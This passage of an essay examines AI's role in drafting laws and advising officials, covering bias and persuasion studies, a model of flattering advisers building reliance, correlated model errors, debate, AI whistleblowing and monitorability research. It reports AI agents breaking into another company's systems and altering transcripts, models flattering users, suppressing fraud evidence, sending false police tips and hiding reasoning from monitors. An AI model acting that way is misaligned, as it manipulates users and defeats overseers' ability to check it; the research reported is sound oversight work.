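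The model itself may influence laws without anyone intending it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, points out that language models learn from existing laws and may pull new ones towards past practice. This could have a larger effect than any single bad drafter. If 400 House offices each rely on an inexperienced aide, the aides' mistakes will vary and some will cancel out, but if all the offices use the same two or three chatbots, the same narrow definition of "state" could turn up in dozens of bills.

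AI companies have a strong interest in the laws that govern AI, and Priestley worries that one of them could subtly adjust its model to favour the policies it wants. When she asked a chatbot for evidence of AI's harms, she was surprised that it provided some. That is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot could answer such a question frankly and still write a loophole into a bill.

### Errors and steering

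Reporters have documented errors in AI drafts, including bad citations, overly narrow definitions and a proposed rule document that contained no rule. In June 2026 the head of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that fewer than 3% of the AI bill summaries the agency had tested met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

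People have also used AI openly for political ends. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes the tool that helped them, which generates text meant to comply with the Senate's rule on what may go into a budget bill that needs only a simple majority. The members chose the aim and announced it, so AI made them more effective without taking any decision away from them. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about DOGE's tool, whose promoters plainly wanted fewer regulations.

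One worry is that a model or its maker could covertly steer American lawmaking. No case has been documented so far, although experiments have found that biased AI text can shift people's opinions. Steering would be hard to detect in a single bill, because a planted definition looks exactly like a chatbot's mistake. A pattern across many bills would be better evidence. Researchers could ask a model to draft hundreds of bills, half giving grants and half imposing a tax. If the drafts left Puerto Rico out of both equally often, the omissions would probably just be errors, but if they left it out of the grants and included it in the taxes, the researchers would have reason to look further.

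Fixing the errors could make hidden choices harder to find. A reviewer who rejects 97 summaries out of 100 has to read every one. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that she will read less closely once nearly all of them are good. A clause that is legally flawless but leaves somebody out is then more likely to get past her.

### The California proposal

No American rules limit the use of AI to write laws, according to McQue. Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that the amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then the voters' approval. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and to help draft them. A law would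 become invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in making it.

Krell didn't explain how anyone would establish that. Calo told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. In the lead-pipe example, one person decided to spend $1 billion, a person read most of the bill and hundreds of people voted for it, but none of them decided to leave out Puerto Rico. The amendment might or might not apply to that bill, depending on whether judges look at the whole law or at each clause. It would also give legislators a reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosing it would put their own laws at risk.

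Cary Coglianese, a law professor, worries that legislators who rely on AI will stop thinking problems through, but he also thinks AI could reduce human mistakes and prejudices in lawmaking. Krell's amendment, as she describes it, applies only to AI, so a member could still introduce a lobbyist's model bill without reading it.

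## AI systems that only give advice

Maggy Krell's amendment would still let California's legislators ask AI systems for advice. That seems much safer than letting AI write the law, because legislators can ignore advice they dislike. AI safety researchers have long discussed a stronger version of this idea, called boxing, which holds that even a very capable AI system would be safe if it could only answer questions and had no control over machines, money or other software. But from the beginning, some worried that a persuasive system could get the people who read its answers to act for it.

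Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of how a person can lose power to an AI that only advises them. For example, a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions might check the route at first. Because the assistant is usually right, she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the way without it, even though she was always free to ignore its directions.

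### When it pays to build reliance

In Oberman's model, a share ε (epsilon) of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what she would have done anyway. A message that builds reliance with strength η (eta) raises ε by η(1 − ε), so it has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice.

The adviser earns approval in every round and chooses between two kinds of message. It can give the most helpful answer, which doesn't change ε, or it can flatter her or encourage her to depend on it. The second kind of message is slightly less useful and earns c less approval. People who rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so approval also rises by α for each unit of ε. Approval in the next round counts for γ (gamma) times as much as approval now.

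In one of Oberman's examples, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and γ is 0.95. The first flattering message costs 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which earns an extra 0.01 in every later round. A 15-round session has 14 later rounds, so the extra approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097,

slightly less than the message cost. One more round brings the total to 0.102, and the message pays for itself.

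Oberman calculates the switch between 15 and 16 rounds, and the other figures in the table follow from the same formulas. ε starts at zero in each session.

| Length of session | Later approval from the first flattering message | Flattering messages in the best policy | Highest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 0.11 |
| No end | 0.190 | 64 | 0.47 |

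The switch at 16 rounds has little effect, because the adviser sends only one flattering message per session and ε barely moves. If nothing ever resets ε, the adviser flatters for about 64 rounds, until ε reaches roughly 0.47. By then a new flattering message adds only about half as much reliance as the first one did, which is too little to make up for what the adviser loses by sending it. The adviser gives helpful answers from then on, but ε stays there because reliance doesn't fade in this example.

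A more patient adviser goes further, stopping at about 0.90 if γ is 0.99, while one with γ below about 0.91 never flatters. So an AI system with the same reward could be harmless in a product with short sessions but build reliance in one that remembers its users for years. Testing the system's answers before launch wouldn't reveal the difference.

The person in the example can do a hard task that she values or an easy one that she doesn't, and the adviser steers her towards the easy one. Without the adviser, she would always do the hard task. At an ε of 0.47, she does it only 53% of the time. An adviser that always recommended the hard task wouldn't make her worse off, but she would be just as vulnerable if its advice changed. Similarly, the minister with an excellent official has less control but is no worse off.

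### Caps and resets

A regulator might check that no single answer can change a person's behaviour by more than ε, her current reliance on the adviser. In Oberman's model, every message passes this check automatically. If ε is zero at launch, no message can have any effect, but once ε has grown to 0.47, a message can have a large effect and still pass.

An outside cap on ε works better. For example, a ministry could require its staff to decide at least 80% of cases without the AI system. This limits how much control they can lose from then on, though the adviser still gains from building reliance up to the cap. Oberman's general guarantee is also rather weak. A person who sticks to her own best plan loses at most ε/(1 − γ)² in total, which is 400ε when γ is 0.95. Since she could gain at most 20 in total, the guarantee is informative only if the cap is below 0.05. With a cap of 0.2, the loss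 in the two-task example is much smaller, at 20% of what she could gain.

A reset returns ε to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds, which removes the adviser's reason to build reliance if sessions are short enough. But ε describes the person's behaviour, so deleting the assistant's memory may not reset it. A driver who has stopped checking the route will probably still follow the directions tomorrow, even if the assistant's memory of her has been deleted. Oberman allows for this by letting ε restart above zero, in which case the person is open to influence from the first round.

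Neither resets nor caps undo earlier decisions. Suppose a lake is clean, and in every round the adviser recommends a step that would poison it for good. With a cap of 5%, the chance that the lake is still clean after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, even if nobody breaks the cap. Resets and caps also don't restore skills that people lose through lack of practice. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and an assistant that forgets is less useful.

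### What the result depends on

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the formulas imply that an adviser with a γ of 0.95 would never build it. The adviser would also have no reason to build reliance if it didn't lead people to give higher ratings. The result describes the best possible policy for an adviser that maximises approval over many rounds, and real training may not produce such an adviser.

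Oberman also leaves out anything a person learns from the advice. The person either follows the recommendation or does what she had planned. A real official might notice a useful fact in a bad recommendation and choose a third option, or recognise the flattery and become more suspicious.

The model's assumption that helpful answers build no reliance probably makes the danger look smaller than it is. In Aghion and Tirole's account, principals check an adviser less when the adviser is better. If good answers build reliance too, ε can rise in a 15-round session without any flattery.

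### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence on whether people approve of advice that weakens their control. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed Claude moral judgements or decisions that depended on their own values.

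Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked the AI to make the judgement or decision, and they seldom challenged the answer.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the moderate and severe cases got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption about approval, although Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

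Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. But they gave above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect that users have been misled, since people who have been misled usually don't know it.

The effect on training is less clear. Developers often train a second AI system, a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't substantially change how often the assistant took over. So this preference model's scores did little to encourage or discourage building dependence.

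The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's reliance grew, which is what Oberman's model is about. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the cause was new versions of Claude, different users, or users becoming more willing to confide in it. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

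### Deliberate steering

An AI adviser's answers may favour one side because somebody set it up that way, because its training introduced a bias nobody intended, or because it agrees with whatever the user already thinks. If hundreds of officials use the same system, deliberate steering and unintended bias would tend to push them all the same way, while agreeing with the user would push each official further towards what they already thought.

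People often keep their own answer when an AI system disagrees with them, but the system can still influence their judgement. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. When the two disagreed, they changed it about 33% of the time. Working with the system also made their own judgements more biased. The participants weren't officials, and a civil servant might change her answer more often under a deadline, or less often if she knows the subject well.

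A very short conversation with an AI model can shift people's political choices. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide money among four services. Participants then discussed their budget with an AI model and could revise it. The researchers had instructed some of the models to favour liberal or conservative positions, without telling participants. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for Democrats who talked to a conservative model and Republicans who talked to a liberal one.

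| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Compared with people who had talked to a neutral model, the Democrats changed their choices by a statistically significant amount on education and veterans, and the Republicans did so on education and public safety. Participants sent an average of only about five messages. The study measured their choices immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded later. It also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

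The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one. They differed mainly in what they emphasised: the conservative model talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Bias of this kind is hard for a fact-checker to catch. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it made them less susceptible, although the sample may have been too small to show a modest difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less affected, but the evidence is weak.

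AI systems can also give advice while people write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an AI assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. They weren't aware of the change, and it was no smaller when the bias was explained to them before or after the task, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

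This suggests that a warning label may not protect officials. Using such an assistant to write a submission might change both a civil servant's own opinion and the options she gives the minister, so she would defend the submission sincerely.

Even a short summary can shift opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but didn't have a larger effect on policy support. A minister who reads only the one-page version of a long paper is in much the same position, though she may also sign a decision after reading it.

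### Bias that nobody intended

An AI model can favour one side without anyone rigging it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who write with AI, points out that any writing assistant must select which examples and arguments to offer. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier research and concludes that AI models have implicit political preferences.

Such a bias can be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary information. In another part of their study, Fisher and colleagues let participants ask an AI model about obscure policies, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. On policies that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The model may have had a liberal bias, but the researchers suggest that people may not have divided as expected because they had no party line to follow on these subjects,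 and some may have liked the policies once they knew what they were.

Training models to be safe and honest also affects what they recommend. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, measured this with 20 business decisions. In each, one option fitted the values that developers train into their models, and the other served a business aim but conflicted somewhat with those values. For example, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and it can either keep producing and monitor it or stop until it finds the source.

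Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times with neutral wording, then 150 times with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table shows how often the pressure changed a model's most common recommendation, counting only decisions where the model initially favoured the option that fitted developers' values.

| Model | Decisions where it first favoured that option | Recommendation changed under pressure |
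|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before this training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 after this training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two versions of Llama give the best evidence, because they differ only in this later training. Before it, the model leaned towards the developers' values about half the time and its leaning was easy to change, whereas afterwards it nearly always leaned that way and seldom changed.

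Much of this stubbornness may be welcome. A food company's customers would probably be glad that a financial crisis didn't persuade the AI to keep the production line running. Human advisers who resist pressure from above can be valuable for the same reason, as British accounting officers are when they ask for a written order.

Park also argues that better prompts can't overcome these limits, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It used deliberately simple prompts and small models, and the pressure always pushed towards the option the developers' values disfavoured. A manager could also ask the same AI for the best case for continuing production and then decide for herself. The limits matter more if the AI writes the shortlist of options and she never sees what it left out.

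In a second experiment, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. Before the extra training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. The rankings were still almost as unequal as before, so the training hadn't made the model neutral. The developers clearly meant to make it safer, but it is much less clear whether they also meant to move customers ahead of shareholders. A company that uses the model for budget advice would get that preference either way.

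Park suggests that organisations may be especially tempted to hand over to AI the decisions they argue about most. If two departments can't agree whether speed or safety matters more, an AI model that consistently favours one can settle the question without further argument. The organisation may then lose practice at settling such disputes itself, which would make it harder to stop using the model.

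### Ministers, officials and chatbots

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Claude, for an hour or two a day. He gives the chatbot his unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, and thinks about the result. He usually repeats this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in AI, asked his ministry for his prompts. According to the group's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister.

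Ideas he develops in these conversations are likely to affect what he asks his officials to do, even though the ministry may count the conversations as private. The chatbot could also make him less dependent on his officials by suggesting an option they had left out. Four or five exchanges are far fewer than the 15 rounds in Oberman's example, but he keeps asking from one day to the next.

Other governments have used chatbots on a larger scale. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its own staff, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and they sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it, partly because commercial products had become freely available to many departments. British officials still have AI advisers, but outside companies now have more control over how those advisers behave.

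We know very little about what officials ask AI systems. New Scientist obtained a short list of questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They were fairly harmless. He asked, for example, which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious".

It is just as hard to show that a chatbot changed a decision. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that produced the same rates. Several chatbots gave that formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was crude. AlgorithmWatch admits that a link between the chatbots and the tariffs cannot be proved, and the formula is simple enough that an official could have arrived at it without help.

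### Telling officials what they want to hear

Government guidance often tells officials to give a chatbot context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch tested how such context can affect an answer. It had an AI model reply to two emails about regulating AI and state which side the evidence supported. One email came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from that of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. The reply to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office was that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence.

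AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also described their senders' differing worries about regulation, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to the recipient. The stated opinions, rather than the names, could therefore have caused the reversal. The group also found cases where similar changes made no difference, or where the model pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular view. It didn't try to measure how often each happened.

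This kind of flattery gives the AI system's maker little control over policy, because the system's answer changes to suit each minister. But flattery can still help an adviser gain influence later. In Oberman's model, flattery builds the reliance that makes the adviser's other advice effective.

In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked an AI model to score the strength of an argument in favour of nuclear power from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the group credited the argument to an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when it credited the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would hold this view, though many people would find the argument more persuasive from a former opponent. The score didn't depend on what the user wanted, so an official who looked only for flattery would miss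 this effect.

An official can check for flattery fairly easily by asking the AI the same question on behalf of a minister with the opposite view. If the recommendation changes, she knows that it depends on the audience. If it stays the same, it could still be biased or deliberately slanted. Both would look the same in a single answer, so to tell them apart she would need another source, and perhaps some knowledge of how the company trained the model.

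Some guidance already encourages part of this. Germany's federal guidelines, for example, tell officials to try several prompts. But most of the documents AlgorithmWatch reviewed ask for human oversight without explaining what a reviewer should do. The British government's guide tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes that they can identify what the AI contributed. When an official skims a briefing and approves it, a human is technically still in the process, but AlgorithmWatch calls this rubber-stamping.

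## Whether AI advisers would dissent, leak or compete

A second opinion is useful only if the second adviser doesn't share the first one's mistakes. A human ministry has some of this independence without planning for it, because its thousands of officials studied in different places, vote for different parties and have different careers to protect. If most of them go along with a bad plan, one may still object, as George Ball did over Vietnam, or leak documents to a newspaper, as Daniel Ellsberg did. An AI advisory system might consist of 10,000 copies of one model, which would all share that model's blind spots and have no press contacts to leak to.

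The contrast between human and AI advisers is easy to exaggerate. Human officials often make the same mistakes as each other, as Qing officials did when they found sorcerers in province after province. AI models can also be stubborn. In Park's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever dropped its recommendation under pressure. But the worry is that all copies of a model would raise the same objections and miss the same problems.

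### Two advisers with the same blind spots

Suppose a minister puts yes-or-no questions to two advisers, each of whom is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. More generally, if each is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the advisers always err together. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of the time.

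| Correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | Never | 10% |

When advisers disagree, the minister can see which questions she needs to look at herself. At a correlation of 0.6, she gets that warning less than half as often, and she has much less reason to be reassured when they agree.

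Hiring more advisers may not help if their errors are correlated. Suppose all the advisers give the same shared answer 60% of the time and work independently the rest of the time, and that both shared and independent answers are wrong 10% of the time. Two advisers are then both wrong 6.4% of the time, and ten advisers are all wrong 6% of the time.

### How often AI models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, it was 42%, compared with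 13% for random picking.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. It doesn't show how often both err, so it can't go into the table above as a correlation of 0.6. Random picking is also a weak baseline, since a good multiple-choice question includes a wrong answer that looks right, and two strangers might well both choose it.

The differences between pairs of models are more worrying. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for which company had made each model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both erred, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

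*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts its measure of similarity for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. It estimates how often two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones would agree. The score is the share of the gap between that rate and full agreement that the real models close. If independent models would agree 80% of the time and the real ones agree 90% of the time, the score is 0.5.

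The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. On two sets of test questions, the more capable models had clearly higher scores. Harder questions explained little of the trend, but they couldn't establish what did.

Both papers tested models that are now well out of date, on questions with known answers. Choosing a limit for drinking water is a different kind of task, and current models may behave differently. But if the trend has continued, today's best models share more mistakes than the ones in these papers did. They may also produce similar ideas. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett that found AI models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. A minister who asks a second model for the option her first one left out may therefore not get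 it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. This may be partly because weak applicants look weak to any competent judge. Still, if every department's AI system ranks a policy option low, it could fail to reach any minister.

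### Models from rival companies

Buying the second adviser from a different company would remove only a small part of the overlap in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company shared only about 2 percentage points more of their wrong answers than two models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 7 points more on the other.

A rival company's model should be more useful against deliberate steering. A company that adjusts its own model to favour a policy can't adjust its competitor's, and the competitor might want to expose the adjustment. The two models also need separate sources of information, as rival human experts do.

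Using one model to grade another can bias the grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

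Kim and colleagues explain part of how this happens. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when another model gives it, and will mark down a better model for giving the right one. A ministry that checked its best AI adviser with a slightly weaker one could therefore overrule the better adviser on just those questions where the better adviser knew more.

A second model might even side with the first. Anthropic has run simulations with models from six companies to test, among other things, whether a model would act against its user's instructions to protect another model.

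### Models that argue opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, which would let the judge supervise far more knowledgeable debaters.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories the judges couldn't read. Two AI debaters had the full text and could support their claims with quotations, which the software checked. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate and 60% without one. AI judges got 76% right with a debate and 48% without one. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing one adviser randomly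 assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

A minister who has no time to read a ninety-page paper is in much the same position as Khan's judges, so debate could help her a good deal in judging claims about what the paper says. It should help less with a forecast, because quoting the paper can't show whether the forecast is right.

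Debate gives each system a reason to attack the other's case, but a debater can attack only the mistakes it recognises. If both debaters are copies of one model, or have learned the same false belief, the judge may never hear about the error. Goel and colleagues suggested studying how similarity between models affects debate.

Assigning the sides also makes disagreement less informative, because the objections become as predictable as Ball's were. An AI system told to argue against each proposal will always find an objection, so the minister has to weigh the arguments herself, which takes time she was already short of.

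### Models that report wrongdoing

The mildest form of dissent is telling the user that a request is a bad idea. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think AI systems may be reluctant to do this because their training makes them flatter users and follow instructions. They borrow the management theory term "zone of indifference", which means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. For an AI system, that range usually includes anything its safety training doesn't rule out. If a minister's AI assistant passes a task to a second system, which passes part of it to a third, each may do its share without asking whether the whole task makes sense. Tomašev and colleagues want systems that sometimes stop to question an instruction even when no rule forbids it.

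Some models already go further in tests. In one staged case from *Why did my model do that?*, a model has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company based in Myanmar. In the company's files, it finds a legal review showing that the main client uses the product to watch and target the population. The model sometimes adds these concerns to the email, sometimes refuses the task, and sometimes polishes the email without mentioning them.

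*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* describes a larger set of staged cases that test when models disclose suspected misconduct to outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's knowledge. The rate of disclosure varied widely between model families. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 models in a scenario where a company profited from fraud and violence. Most of the models suppressed the evidence, though some refused. A ministry that buys an AI adviser today would therefore have to test it to find out whether it would report misconduct, help conceal it or do neither.

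*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers should train AI systems to report misconduct properly. AI systems working inside an organisation can read its files and messages, so they may see evidence that no single employee sees. Their current response to misconduct is unintended, and nobody has trained them to match the seriousness of a report to the strength of the evidence.

The most practical objection to letting AI systems report wrongdoing is that they would make too many false reports. Suppose an AI system reads 100,000 files a year, and ten of them contain real wrongdoing. It reports nine of those ten, but also wrongly reports one in every thousand of the others. It would then make nine true reports and about 100 false ones, so more than 90% of its reports would accuse people who did nothing wrong. A human official who reads a few hundred files a year and knows the people involved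 would rarely make that many false accusations.

This has already happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter apparently describe the same case in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), where they write that Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

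Another objection is that an AI adviser that could inform outsiders would be judging which of a minister's secrets deserved protection. Some secrets are legitimate, such as Kissinger's trip to Beijing in 1971. If every ministry used the same model, the company that trained it would in effect have set the standard for secrecy across the whole government. Ministers might also stop confiding in the system, which would make its advice worse.

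In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) favour machine whistleblowing under strict rules. They point out that an AI system has at least two masters, the organisation that produces it and the person who uses it, and owes each some confidentiality. In their scheme, a report goes first to the organisation's own compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator only if that fails or the matter is urgent. Someone also has to check the claim against the logs before it counts as protected whistleblowing. They admit that companies have reasons to resist, including the risk that attackers would use the reporting channel to extract secrets.

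They limit this protection to reports about the producer, which they define as the organisation that makes or deploys the system. They treat reports about the user as exceptions to confidentiality, as when a doctor warns the police about a patient. A ministry that runs its own assistant is both producer and user, so it is unclear which rules would apply if the assistant found evidence against the minister.

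Compliance staff would at least give the system a way to report concerns without calling the police. But like the State Department's Dissent Channel, this helps only if the people who receive the report want to fix the problem.

### Questioning copies and keeping logs

An AI adviser may have no disloyal colleagues, but its principal can examine it in ways that no civil servant would tolerate. She can have her staff question a hundred copies separately, keep everything they write and read the reasoning that many models set down before they answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

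Questioning people separately works because conspirators struggle to keep their stories consistent. Copies of one AI model can all give the same slanted answer without coordinating, because they had the same training, so a hundred identical answers from them may be little better evidence than one.

Changing the question works better. Officials could submit the same file twice, altering only which company would profit from the cheapest option, and see whether the recommendation changes. They could repeat this five hundred times with copies that remember nothing of the earlier attempts, which would be impossible with a permanent secretary. The test would expose a bias towards a particular company, but only if someone had thought to check for it.

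Logs have already proved useful, within limits. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful ones that it had missed. The investigators also couldn't question the main model. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since adopted would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, so the failure was partly due to nobody monitoring the agents.

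A break-in leaves traces outside the model, whereas a slanted recommendation is only text. Logs will show that the adviser recommended the middle option but may not show why. The model's written reasoning therefore matters more for detecting slanted advice than for detecting a break-in.

### Reading the reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight could weaken.

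By December AISI had measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One such property was models' need to write out their working on hard problems. According to the report's figures, as given by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing anything down. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take six minutes.

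An AI adviser that can do forty minutes' worth of a good student's mathematical reasoning without writing it down could leave a lot out of its written advice. Ranking three options for a minister might take less reasoning than that, although nobody knows how well results on mathematics problems carry over to policy judgements. The model could then choose an option first and write the reasoning afterwards to justify it, as human officials do in many of their submissions.

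The AISI researchers also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, and that recent models have more control over the content of their written reasoning when told to use it. They had no figures for how common such control is in ordinary use. They still consider monitoring useful, but see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. This forecast is based on separate experiments that used imperfect proxies for monitorability.

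A minister's staff could not read all this reasoning anyway. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest they might, the monitor could accept a bad argument.

### Looking inside the model

If a model no longer writes its reasoning down, researchers can try to read the numbers it computes along the way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn those numbers into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have contained. When Anthropic examined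 Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes took a situation to be a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported this.

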